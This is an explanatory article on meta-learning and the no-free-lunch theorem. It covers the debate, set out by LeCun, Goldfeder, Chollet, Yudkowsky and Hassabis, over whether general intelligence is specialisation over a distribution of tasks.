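# Meta-learning and the claim that a general learner is a specialist over a distribution of tasks

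## Tasks, task distributions and learning to learn

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is the part of machine learning that studies how a system can use its experience of many problems to learn a new one faster or better. An ordinary image classifier might learn only to tell cats from dogs, whereas a meta-learning system trains on many classification problems with the aim of learning the next one from a few labelled pictures. The idea dates from the 1980s and has gained importance because large language models do something similar. When a user gives such a model a few worked examples, it can often continue the pattern without being retrained.

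Some researchers hold that a general learner is a specialist in a distribution of tasks. A chess engine is plainly a specialist, since its designers fitted it to chess and it can do nothing else. A system that can learn many different things looks like the opposite, but on this view it is specialised too. The claim bears on an old argument about what "general" intelligence could mean. It may remove the opposition between specialist and generalist, or it may support the view that all intelligence is specialised. Judging it requires a few exact definitions.

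### Tasks, learners and inductive bias

A task is one learning problem, such as predicting a function from examples or learning a game. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) formally defines a task as a pair consisting of an environment, which produces observations in response to actions, and a utility function, which scores the whole episode. In supervised learning, a simple case, the environment presents inputs and later their correct labels, and the score is the number of labels the learner predicted correctly.

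For such tasks, a learner is a mapping from a set of labelled examples and a new input to a predicted label. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) count the mapping as a learning algorithm only if its predictions improve as the set of examples grows, so a fixed lookup table does not qualify, however accurate it is.

Examples alone never determine what to predict for a new input. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of an unknown function from the whole numbers 0 to 18 to the same range, which sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would predict that it sends 0 to 0, supposing that the function returns its input. But the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, with arithmetic modulo 19, fits the three examples just as well and sends 0 to 9. About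 288 quintillion functions fit the examples, and equal numbers of them send 0 to each of the nineteen possible values.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the same data. It can be explicit, as with prior probabilities, implicit in the architecture of a neural network, or a rule of thumb such as trying low-degree polynomials first. This rule suits the example above, but Ebtekar and colleagues point out that it would do badly on a function that rounds its input down to the nearest ten, which most people would also call simple.

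A task distribution assigns a probability to each task in some family, which describes how often a learner will meet it. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) calls this distribution an "environment", as older learning theory did, but the term is easy to confuse with the environment inside a single task.

### The outer loop and the inner loop

Kirsch and colleagues build tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. To make one task, they multiply the pixels of every image by the same random matrix, which destroys the spatial layout, and shuffle the ten labels, so that every 3 might be labelled 7. They make each new task with a different matrix and shuffle. Within a task, a network receives the scrambled images one at a time and must predict each label before it sees the correct one. It can only guess on the first image of an unfamiliar task, but by the hundredth it has seen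 99 labelled examples.

The improvement within one task is the inner loop. The outer loop is much slower: an optimiser looks at the network's errors over a batch of tasks, shifts the weights a little in the direction that would have reduced them, and repeats this with batch after batch. It works to minimise the following quantity, the meta-training objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D\sim p(D)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\big(f_\theta(D_{1:j-1},\,x_j),\;y_j\big)\right]$$

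Here D is a task, represented as a sequence of N labelled examples, and p(D) is the task distribution. The network f with weights θ receives the first j − 1 examples and the next input, x_j, and predicts a label. The loss ℓ measures the prediction's error against the correct label y_j. The sum adds the losses for all the predictions, and the expectation averages this total over tasks. Early predictions count as much as late ones, so a network gets a low J only if it learns quickly. Ordinary machine learning does not average over tasks. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) contrasts its practice of training parameters for a specific task with meta-learning, which trains them to generalise across a distribution of tasks.

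Suppose that ℓ is the usual cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A perfect outer loop, one that reaches the lowest possible J, would then produce a network that outputs, at every step, the true probability of the next label given the examples so far, when tasks are drawn from p. Such a predictor is a Bayes mixture, which averages the predictors for all tasks and weights each by its probability given the data. Real networks only approximate it, but the ideal case shows that meta-training turns the task distribution into the learner's inductive bias.

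The weights can stay fixed after meta-training. Kirsch and colleagues test their network by running it on a sequence of examples and reading off the prediction, with no further optimisation. Each new example adds only to the input and to the network's activations, the temporary values it computes from that input. Improving from examples in the input without changing the weights is called in-context learning. MAML, a well-known alternative from 2017, instead uses the outer loop to find good starting weights, which the inner loop then adjusts by ordinary gradient descent, a learning algorithm that people designed.

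A network whose predictions improve over a sequence may be learning an unfamiliar task, or it may have memorised its training tasks and be using the examples to recognise which one it has been given. Kirsch and colleagues distinguish the latter, task identification, from general-purpose learning, where performance also improves on unseen tasks that differ significantly from the training tasks. Which of these a network learns to do depends partly on task diversity, meaning the number of training tasks and how much they differ. The most severe test is an out-of-distribution task, one that the training distribution could not produce, or almost never would.

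Researchers proposed nested learning processes before hardware made them practical. In his thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a system should treat every problem as at least two: solving it and improving the strategies for solving it. He conceded that the available machines fell clearly short of what one of his two approaches required. Thrun and Pratt's *Learning to Learn* (1998) collected work on the subject when, in their view, machine learning was moving from academic research into practical use. In *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent* (2001), Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell put both learning processes into a neural system. They motivated the design with the example of a human expert who sees a statistical method overfit and improves it. They aimed to replace the expert with a supervisory system that runs a fixed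 learning algorithm and adjusts a subordinate recurrent network, which learns each task. In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a large language model trained to predict text. It picked up many tasks from demonstrations in its input, and since then "in-context learning" has mostly referred to what language models do. Nobody had specified a task distribution for GPT-3, so if it has one, it is implicit in the training text.

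### No free lunch

The task distribution matters so much because of the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert proved a version for supervised learning in 1996. As *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) states it, every learner averages exactly 50% accuracy on unseen inputs across all binary classification problems.

A small example with three inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, shows why. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions, written 000, 001, 010 and so on. Suppose a learner sees that the first two labels are both 0. Only 000 and 001 remain, and they differ on the third label. If all eight functions were equally likely at the start, these two still are, so the third label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Ebtekar and colleagues prove the general case by the same kind of counting. Among the functions that fit the training data, every possible label for an unseen input appears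 equally often.

Now suppose that the two constant functions, 000 and 111, have a probability of 45% each, and the other six share the remaining 10%, or about 1.7% each. After 0, 0 the two candidates, 000 and 001, have weights of 45 and 1.7, so the guess "0" is right with probability 45/46.7, or about 96%. If 001 and 110, whose third label differs from the first two, have 45% each instead, the weights are swapped and the same guess is right about 4% of the time.

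| | All eight equally likely | Mostly constant | Mostly reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 000 and of 111 | 12.5% each | 45% each | 1.7% each |
| Probability of 001 and of 110 | 12.5% each | 1.7% each | 45% each |
| Probability of each of the other four | 12.5% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Chance that "0" is right after 0, 0 | 50% | 96% | 4% |
| Overall accuracy of repeating the first label | 50% | 93% | 7% |

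The bottom row shows a crude learner that always predicts that the third label will match the first. It is right on four of the eight functions, and its accuracy is the total probability of those four. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) generalizes this sum by expressing the performance of any supervised learner as an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry per possible target function. One can think of one vector as how probable each function is and the other as how well the learner does on it, so a learner performs well overall when it does well on the more probable functions.

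Meta-training on the mostly constant tasks would therefore move a network towards predicting 0 after 0, 0 with 96% confidence. The same network, trained with the same optimiser on the mostly reversing tasks, would come to predict 1 with equal confidence. Averaged over all eight functions with equal weight, both learners are only as accurate as a coin flip. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates this with a figure that plots the performance of a general-purpose classifier and several others over all possible distributions, with the same area under every curve.

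The No Free Lunch theorem averages over every possible function, and once there are more than a few inputs, nearly all of these functions have no pattern. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to guessing a function made by rolling dice, and objects that inventing a technology or carrying out a plan in the real world is nothing like that. The objection is sound, because the theorem only rules out a learner that beats chance on average over all conceivable tasks, and hardly anybody claims to have one. Neither the theorem nor the objection settles how wide a range of real tasks a single learner can cover, or how well.

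Ebtekar and colleagues show that the theorem's difficulty remains when a learner tries to get the right bias from experience, which is the purpose of the outer loop. If every possible sequence of tasks is equally likely, then even after ten constant functions in a row, the eleventh task is equally likely to be any of the eight functions. They make the same argument about evolution with an imaginary population of creatures, each wired from birth to compute some function. Each day, only the creatures that give the correct output survive. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all functions, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection here works exactly like Bayesian updating, with the starting population as the prior, and neither can improve predictions if that prior is uniform.

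Meta-learning gets round this by assuming that future tasks come from the same distribution as past ones. The guarantees in Jonathan Baxter's theory of learning to learn depend on this assumption, which past tasks cannot prove.

### The claim and two ways to read it

Majumdar defines the generality of an agent as its average performance over tasks from a stated distribution, within a stated budget of computation, memory, data and time. Majumdar therefore regards the claim that a system is general as undefined, rather than false, unless it names the distribution. The definition has the same form as the meta-training objective, with performance in place of loss, so an outer loop that lowers J over some distribution p raises generality in Majumdar's sense, relative to p.

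In its strict form, the claim is that fitting a chess engine and fitting a general learner are the same operation applied to different task distributions. The chess engine's distribution puts all the probability on a single task, while the general learner's spreads it over many.

Meta-learning over a broad distribution of tasks can produce a learning procedure, whereas a narrow distribution produces only a skill. With a single task, the outer loop can learn the solution in advance, leaving the inner loop nothing to learn. But if images of the digit 3 are labelled 7 in one task and 2 in the next, no fixed mapping from images to labels does well on both, so the system must work out the labels from each task's examples to reach a low loss.

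Some conclude from this that specialists and generalists differ only in degree, according to how broad a range of tasks they fit. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues along these lines that humans cannot learn everything, but their ability to learn is immensely more general than that of Deep Blue, the chess computer. *On the Measure of a Model* also defends generality as a sound notion and defines it over a distribution of tasks.

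Others would read the claim as a concession that the learner is not general. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that an algorithm outperforms others by fitting its target problem well. They allow that people adapt remarkably well within the range of tasks for which they evolved. But they argue that a definition of intelligence that covers only some tasks is not truly general, and that "general in a limited sense" is a contradiction in terms. Yann LeCun, a co-author, has disputed the matter in public with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

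Both camps can accept every formula above. They disagree partly over the use of the word "specialist" and partly over empirical questions. The word describes a learner well if it fails as soon as its tasks depart from the training distribution, but badly if its inner loop also works on tasks that the distribution would almost never have produced. Even then, by the no-free-lunch theorem, there will always be some further set of tasks on which the learner does worse than chance. Experiments can settle how far beyond their training tasks such learners succeed, and how much skill at each single task they give up for breadth.

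## The case that all intelligence is specialised

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, argued against the forecast that someone will build a "seed AI" slightly better than people at solving problems in general, that it will design a better AI, and that repeating this step will soon leave human intelligence far behind. Chollet thought the forecast assumed that intelligence is a general problem-solving ability, located in a single brain or machine, that can grow without limit whatever its surroundings. He denied that any such ability exists.

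Chollet inferred from the no-free-lunch theorem that intelligence, if it is a problem-solving algorithm, makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky answers the essay passage by passage, quotes this reasoning. Chollet thought observation supported his conclusion. The AI programs of the time played Go or sorted images into 10,000 known categories. He wrote that an octopus is specialised in the problem of being an octopus, and a human in the problem of being human.

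Chollet then imagined a newly formed human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, and asked whether it would ever learn to use its eight limbs, or survive more than a few days. A human brain starts with built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a head that moves. The vestibulo-ocular reflex, for example, turns the eyes against the movement of the head to keep the image steady. Chollet held that an infant needs these expectations to begin taking control of its body.

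The thought experiment fits the vocabulary of meta-learning well, with evolution as the outer loop and a lifetime as the inner loop. Human ancestors met many kinds of food, danger and companion, but always in a body with two hands and a mobile head, so evolution could build assumptions about that body into the brain. Controlling an octopus's body would be an especially hard out-of-distribution task, because it violates an assumption that the learner may be unable to revise. Yudkowsky replied that whether a human brain could revise it with enough practice is an empirical question, but nobody can run the experiment.

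Chollet also thought that people owe much of their apparent generality to their culture. He said that children who grew up in the wild could no longer acquire language or human behaviour after returning to society, though he granted that the evidence was scarce. He also argued that a single human cannot design an intelligence in a single lifetime, because none of the billions of people who have lived has done so (quoted by the news site Mind Matters, 2018). That is weak evidence about what is possible, because nearly all of them lived before computers. But his broader point about culture affects how one counts tasks. If a person can become a surgeon or a pilot only with teachers, books and instruments, that breadth comes partly from civilisation and not only from a learning algorithm in the head.

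### Chess and the feeling of being general

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, said on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and called the concept "complete BS". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised.

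LeCun's main example was chess. Looking ahead means exploring a tree of possible moves. With about 30 legal moves in each position, looking three moves ahead for each side means considering 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences. LeCun argues that humans play badly because the brain lacks the speed and memory for such a search, whereas a computer has both. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, he remarks that a $30 gadget can beat the person who bought it at chess.

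LeCun gives other examples besides chess. People once made careers of calculating tables of logarithms, and science-fiction writers imagined testing a robot's intelligence by asking it to solve an integral. Computers now do both easily, but no robot can yet do what a cat can do. This pattern, in which a task's difficulty for people may not match its difficulty for computers, is known as Moravec's paradox.

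Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, use these examples in an argument about why people think they are general. They distinguish two meanings that others give the word. One is that an ordinary educated adult can plan, move about, handle objects and think abstractly, which covers a great many purposes. The other is that humans as a group can specialise in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They consider both circular, because each defines generality by what humans do and then concludes that humans are general.

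Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen to test the claim that humans can specialise in anything. Many regard him as the greatest chess player in history, so he shows how far humans can adapt to chess. Yet a programmer today can easily write software that plays far better. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that his reputation reflects how poorly other people play. They also point to echolocation, which some animals do better than any human can.

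At a summit in India in February 2026, LeCun explained the illusion that human intelligence is general by saying that people can imagine only the problems they can understand (Hindustan Times, *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*). Someone who tested their own vocabulary using only the words they could think of would get full marks, and the feeling that our intelligence is general may be no better evidence that it is.

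This explanation discredits the feeling but doesn't establish how narrow people are. The evidence for that has to come from the examples, which concern weaknesses people know about. Carlsen's case shows a limit on how well humans can play chess, not an inability to learn it. It counts against human generality only if being general requires a high level of skill by a non-human standard, as Goldfeder and colleagues think it should.

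The examples rest on three arguments with different conclusions. The argument from the no-free-lunch theorem applies to every possible learner, even one with unlimited memory, and implies that no learner can succeed at everything. The argument from finite resources applies to real machines and brains, and implies that a broad learner will do worse at each task than a narrow one. The argument from evolution is about humans in particular and explains which tasks they are suited to.

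### The argument from the theorem

LeCun takes the no-free-lunch theorems to mean that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. This is stronger than the statement that all learners have the same average, but a short calculation supports it. Suppose that a learner has finished studying its examples and must now answer yes or no for 100 new inputs. By the counting behind the theorem, every combination of correct answers is equally common among the functions that fit the examples. The share of these functions on which it gets at least 90 right is therefore the chance of getting at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin:

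$$2^{-100}\sum_{k=90}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\approx 1.5\times 10^{-17}$$

That is about one function in 65 quadrillion. A different learner may succeed on different functions, but the share stays exactly the same.

LeCun has made a similar argument about vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and if each is either active or inactive, they can carry 2^1,000,000 patterns. A rule that sorts these patterns into two classes must assign a class to each one, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such rules. A brain can compute hardly any of them. If its complete wiring took a billion billion (10^18) bits to describe, it could be wired in at most 2^(10^18) ways. Specifying an arbitrary rule takes 2^1,000,000 bits, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

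To show that the limitation is physical, LeCun imagines cutting the optic nerve in infancy and reconnecting its fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain would receive the same information as before, but LeCun is sure that it would never learn to see as well. Signals from neighbouring points would arrive at distant neurons, and the visual cortex mostly connects neurons that are close together. Because Kirsch and colleagues' network receives the pixels in a new random order in every task, it does not have this difficulty, but it also cannot benefit from knowing in advance which pixels are neighbours.

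The objection that almost all functions have no pattern also applies here. LeCun replies that what counts as a pattern depends on the observer. By any measure of complexity, he tells Manyika, almost everything is random and only a tiny number of things are simple. For example, if a string of 100 bits is "simple" when it has a description of 80 bits or fewer in some chosen language, there are fewer than 2^81 such descriptions for 2^100 strings, so fewer than one string in 500,000 is simple. Choosing another language would change which strings are simple, but they would be just as rare.

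LeCun compares this to the physics of gases. The ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature, and leaves out the position and velocity of every molecule. Physicists call what they leave out entropy or heat. On this view, setting aside the "patternless" tasks before measuring generality assumes a particular learner's idea of a pattern, and therefore its specialisation. This is a better answer than repeating the theorem but, like the theorem, it rules out only what he calls a "completely general" intelligence.

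Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) face a dilemma. If a definition covers every computable task, which is how they read Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 account of intelligence, nobody can build a system that satisfies it. If it covers only some tasks, such as those a well-educated adult can do, the system is not general. They also object that testing OpenAI's definition, which refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, would require an endlessly growing set of benchmarks.

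They foresee the reply that this is a quarrel over a word. They answer that the word names the goal of a whole field, and that researchers who believe humans are general may settle for imitating humans, which would be far too limited an aim. Much of the dispute is verbal, as LeCun's own position shows. He tells Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and that his objection is to the word "general".

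### The argument from finite resources

Even a learner that ignored the patternless functions would have to divide its energy, memory and training among the rest. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that concentrating a finite amount of energy on a finite set of tasks will outperform spreading it over infinitely many, because the energy for each task falls towards zero as the number of tasks grows.

This holds exactly if every task gets an equal share. An unequal division can give every task something, for instance half the energy to one task, a quarter to the next, an eighth to the next and so on. But if a task needs at least an amount *e* of energy to be learned well and the total is *E*, at most *E/e* tasks can receive enough, however the learner divides it.

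The argument assumes that energy spent on one task does nothing for another. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure, and meta-learning depends on this. But they argue that sharing can also do harm, which researchers call negative transfer. It happens when tasks compete for the same capacity or when training pushes the network's weights in opposite directions. Suppose two tasks share a single weight *w*, with losses (*w* − 1)² and (*w* + 1)². A specialist can reach zero loss on the first task with *w* = 1, or on the second with *w* = −1. A network that minimises the sum of the two losses ends up at *w* = 0, with a loss of 1 on each task. An input identifying the task would remove the conflict, but the network would need extra capacity to use it.

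Computation imposes a further limit. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver, on the principle that a program can solve any problem by searching for an answer if it can check whether an answer is right. LeCun says they had not realised that the search is usually intractable. A salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to compare, and one visiting 20 cities has about 60 million billion. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same point about planning. In STRIPS, a standard way of writing down planning problems, the world is a list of facts that are either true or false, so 20 facts allow about a million situations and 60 allow more than a billion billion. An agent that has to handle only certain kinds of goals and actions can exploit their regularities to avoid the worst cases, but an agent for arbitrary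 environments cannot.

A single large AI model can translate, write code and answer medical questions, which may seem to refute the claim that all intelligence is specialised. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that many such models are specialised inside. These models contain many sub-networks, usually called experts, and a router that sends each part of the input to only a few of them. They gain breadth by adding specialised parts, which Goldfeder and colleagues take as an admission by engineers that sharing the whole network across all tasks works less well. But a system made of specialised parts can have a much broader range than any one part, just as a hospital can treat many more illnesses than any one of its specialists.

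Their best-known example is a system that must fold both proteins and laundry. They expect it to lose to a specialist at each task, and they cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structure, as a success of concentrating on one problem. They add that the combined system might keep up if it recovered specialisation internally, for example through routing. This qualification makes the prediction hard to refute, because if a broad system matched the specialists, one could always credit the specialised parts inside it.

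The position is compatible with the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that methods that exploit growing computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton and distinguish a designer's knowledge of a domain from a model's concentration on it. They argue that designers of a protein model may need to know less and less about proteins, while the model still gains from training only on proteins. LeCun is somewhat less strict in his conversation with Manyika. He observes that the models that work well for proteins are specialised, but he hopes for more generic ones, which scientists could train on data from many sources and then adjust to a particular experiment.

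### The argument from evolution

Biologists have long studied the same trade-off. Goldfeder and colleagues draw on the ecological idea that a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments, but never the ideal combination for any one of them. A change that helps in one niche often does harm in another, so selection tends to favour organisms that closely fit local conditions. They see a similar process in markets, where firms that fall below the required standard disappear, and they expect buyers to abandon AI models that are too costly or inaccurate for the task.

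If human intelligence is specialised, people should be best at the tasks that mattered for survival. They do walk over rough ground and recognise objects without effort, while they are slow and bad at chess and long calculations, which did not matter for survival. On this view, Moravec's paradox is to be expected, and so are the systematic errors that psychologists find in human judgement. Those errors may come from rules of thumb that served people well in ancestral conditions and now mislead them. Goldfeder and colleagues see these errors as an opportunity to aim specialised AI at problems where human intuition is unreliable, such as statistics with many variables.

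The pattern is real, but the fact that evolution selected for certain tasks does not show that the resulting abilities work only on those tasks. No ancestor survived by doing algebra, and Hassabis has stressed how much brains that evolved for hunting and gathering have since achieved. He claims that a brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough, and that a person with a finite memory and a finite life can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems. Their reply returns to the argument from limited resources, and it leaves open how much of that fraction evolution prepared people for.

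### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans cannot do. It does not need to have these skills in advance. The researchers propose measuring progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills, because the number of possible skills is unlimited and they cannot all be tested.

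They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, which also concerns the efficiency of learning. Unlike him, they refuse to call such an ability general and reject human performance as the standard. A system that improves by playing against itself can surpass people without imitating them, so they see no reason to guide its development by comparing it with humans beyond the early stages.

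SAI does not prescribe a design, but the paper favours two ingredients. One is self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data by predicting some parts of it from others. This can provide broad background knowledge before any particular task arises. The other is a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions so that a system can plan for a situation it has not met before. According to the paper, one uniform network will probably not be enough, and fast adaptation is likely to require a hierarchy of different models. For important work such as medicine or scientific discovery, the paper recommends building the strongest available specialists and engineering the coordination between them.

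The restriction to useful tasks is meant to exclude an endless supply of pointless ones. Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave "useful" undefined but suggest economic value and social agreement as candidates. They consider the choice of definition largely separate from their argument, but the measurement depends on it. Suppose one system needs 10 examples to learn a first task and 1,000 to learn a second, while another needs 100 for each. If the tasks count equally, the second system is faster, averaging 100 examples against 505. If the first task carries 95% of the weight, the first system is faster, averaging about 60.

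## The case that generality is fitness for a broad class of tasks

People who believe in general intelligence can accept the no-free-lunch theorem, as Yudkowsky did in his 2017 reply to Chollet. He also accepted that a problem-solving algorithm makes sense only in relation to some class of problems. But he argued that in the real world some classes are far broader than others, and that humans can handle a very broad one.

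### Four predictors

Yudkowsky explains this with the task of predicting the flips of a "coin" that may not be fair. The narrowest of his four predictors assigns heads a probability of 0.73 before every flip. No predictor can beat it on a coin whose flips are independent and land heads 73% of the time. On any other coin it stays wrong forever, because no observation changes its output. It is not a learning algorithm under the definition Kirsch and colleagues use.

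Laplace's rule of succession is broader. It assumes that the coin has some fixed probability of landing heads, and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After M heads and N tails, Bayesian inference then gives

$$P(\text{heads})=\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of one half before any flips. After four heads in a row it gives tails a probability of 1/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives heads about 2/3. If each coin is a task, a uniform distribution over the coins' probabilities of heads is a task distribution, and Laplace's rule is its Bayes mixture. On a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, the rule does slightly worse in the early flips than a predictor built for that coin, but it comes to match it. It can also learn a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.

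However, Laplace's rule uses only the totals of heads and tails. If the sequence runs HTHTHT..., the rule's probability of heads keeps returning to 1/2, while a person soon expects the flips to alternate. If it runs HTTHTTHTT..., the probability settles at 1/3, while a person becomes almost certain of each flip.

Solomonoff induction extends this ability to every pattern that a computer program can produce. It is a Bayes mixture over all programs, in which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Ebtekar and colleagues show why such a mixture learns. Let L be a predictor's total log loss on a sequence x, which counts one bit for every flip predicted at 50%. If a mixture ξ gives the predictor ν a weight of w, then

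$$L(\xi,x)-L(\nu,x)\le\log_2\frac{1}{w}$$

A 1,000-bit program has a weight of about 2^−1000, so the mixture loses at most about 1,000 bits more than that program over a sequence of any length. If the program generates a million flips exactly, the mixture loses at most about 1,000 bits, while someone who always answers 50% loses a million. Solomonoff induction therefore does well whenever a much shorter program describes the data. No computer can carry it out, because that would require solving the halting problem, which means determining whether any given program will ever finish.

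The table compares the predictors on four histories. The figures for Laplace's rule come from the formula, and those for the other two are approximate.

| | 73 heads and 27 tails, in no order | 7 heads and 93 tails, in no order | HTT repeated 33 times | Many thousands of binary digits of π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to | heads | heads | heads | the correct next digit |
| Always 0.73 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% or 27% |
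| Laplace's rule | 73% | 8% | 34% | about 50% |
| A person | about 73% | about 7% | nearly 100% | about 50%, unless they recognise π |
| Solomonoff induction | about 73% | about 7% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The ordering disappears if all sequences are equally likely. Any method of guessing the next flip, run on all 1,024 sequences of ten flips, makes no mistakes on exactly one sequence and a single mistake on exactly ten, one for each position where the mistake can fall. Someone who always guesses heads therefore gets at least nine flips right on 11 sequences. Someone who expects alternation does too, on a different 11, so neither is more general by this count.

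The predictors perform differently once some sequences are more common than others. Yudkowsky points out that in the real universe, a million heads in a row are more likely to precede another head than a tail. He calls a world like this "low-entropy", meaning that its sequences contain regularities. In such a world, each predictor in the series works in a wider variety of environments than the one before. In a world that avoided patterns, Solomonoff induction would do slightly worse than always predicting 50%.

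Part of this ordering is exact. Laplace's rule includes the predictor that always answers 0.73, and Solomonoff induction includes Laplace's rule, because the rule is a short program. Where humans belong is a matter of judgement, since they notice repeating patterns easily but estimate frequencies less accurately than Laplace's rule does. Yudkowsky calls the ordering informal and claims it only for "large enough milestones". He nevertheless adds AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in three days by playing against itself, and sees no sharp distinction between it, Laplace's rule, a human and a Solomonoff inductor. On his account, they learn successively more general classes of problem. But neither AlphaGo Zero nor Laplace's rule can do the other's task (playing Go or predicting coins), so ranking them requires deciding how much each kind of task counts.

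### The Moon and the octopus

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's comparison of humans with octopuses by saying that humans solve a much more general problem, which is why people can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot. Humans did not evolve to handle a vacuum, but the Moon resembles the Earth at a deep level because past experience remains a guide to the future there. For example, the next electron an astronaut measures will have the same charge as the last. Yudkowsky agrees that humans would stop functioning in a universe where it might have any charge.

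Whether a task is out of distribution depends on how one describes the distribution. The Moon is far outside a distribution of savannahs and forests, but well inside a distribution of places with stable physical laws. A learner fitted only to how savannahs look would fail on the Moon, while one that had learned to find regularities by experiment could work out what to do there.

Chollet could answer that no single brain reached the Moon, and that civilisation supplied the rocket and the suit. Yudkowsky thinks it matters little whether we count a hundred agents or one, as long as their behaviour is coherent and goal-directed. That may be enough to forecast what humans can achieve, but it does not answer Chollet's point about culture.

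Yudkowsky uses the coin predictors again to answer Chollet's thought experiment about a human brain in an octopus's body. The motor cortex, which controls movement, might resemble the rule that always answers 0.73 and be unable to learn anything else. Or it might resemble Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, which also starts at 73% but changes with new flips. After a thousand flips of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, its estimate would fall to about 13%, and after ten thousand it would be below 8%. Both kinds of brain would be equally clumsy on the first day in the new body, so we couldn't tell from early failure which kind humans have.

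Yudkowsky adds that the motor cortex is only part of human intelligence. People given a console for an octopus-like robot could learn to control it by deliberate reasoning, as they have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, or they could train a machine-learning system to do it. He also expects that evolution would have produced a motor cortex able to adapt to randomly generated bodies if human ancestors had sometimes had such bodies. He imagines a "MotorCortex Zero" that practises on random bodies for three days and can then quickly learn to control any body of that class. This is meta-learning over a distribution of bodies. If it worked, it would show that the narrowness Chollet describes comes from the range of bodies evolution supplied, and that a wider range would produce a more general learner.

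Yudkowsky applies the same argument to Chollet's example of children raised in the wild. Species tend to evolve genes that depend on constant features of their environment. Children have always grown up among other people, so there was no selection pressure for intelligence to develop without them. Children's failure to develop without human company therefore does not show how much of their intelligence comes from culture, or that a learner without this dependence is impossible.

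### General and universal intelligence

Demis Hassabis drew a related distinction in a reply to LeCun on X in December 2025. According to The Decoder, he accused LeCun of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis conceded that any practical, finite system must be specialised to some degree around the distribution it is learning, but he considered the architecture general because in theory it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

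Hassabis described this as generality "in the Turing Machine sense". A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a universal one can run any program. A laptop comes close because it can run any program that fits in its memory, whereas a pocket calculator has a fixed set of functions. Hassabis regards brains and foundation models, which are large AI models, as approximate Turing machines. On this view, Magnus Carlsen has weaknesses at chess because his memory is finite and his moves are timed. Hassabis was more impressed that humans invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 at all.

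Goldfeder and colleagues, who attribute the same objection to Elon Musk, deny confusing the two ideas. They think humans have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to adapt to any computable task. To them, it is far from obvious that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines. Even if brains are, they think the equivalence is irrelevant, because real limits leave people able to handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

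Another difficulty with "anything computable" is that a machine that can run every program may still be unable to find the right one from data. Ebtekar and colleagues note that every computable predictor has a rival, computable in about the same time, that can outperform it without limit. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence of coin flips by always choosing the outcome to which it gives the lower probability, or tails if the two are equal. The sequence is computable, because a program can produce it by running the predictor and applying this rule. Yet the predictor never gives the correct outcome a probability above 50%, however many earlier flips it has as data.

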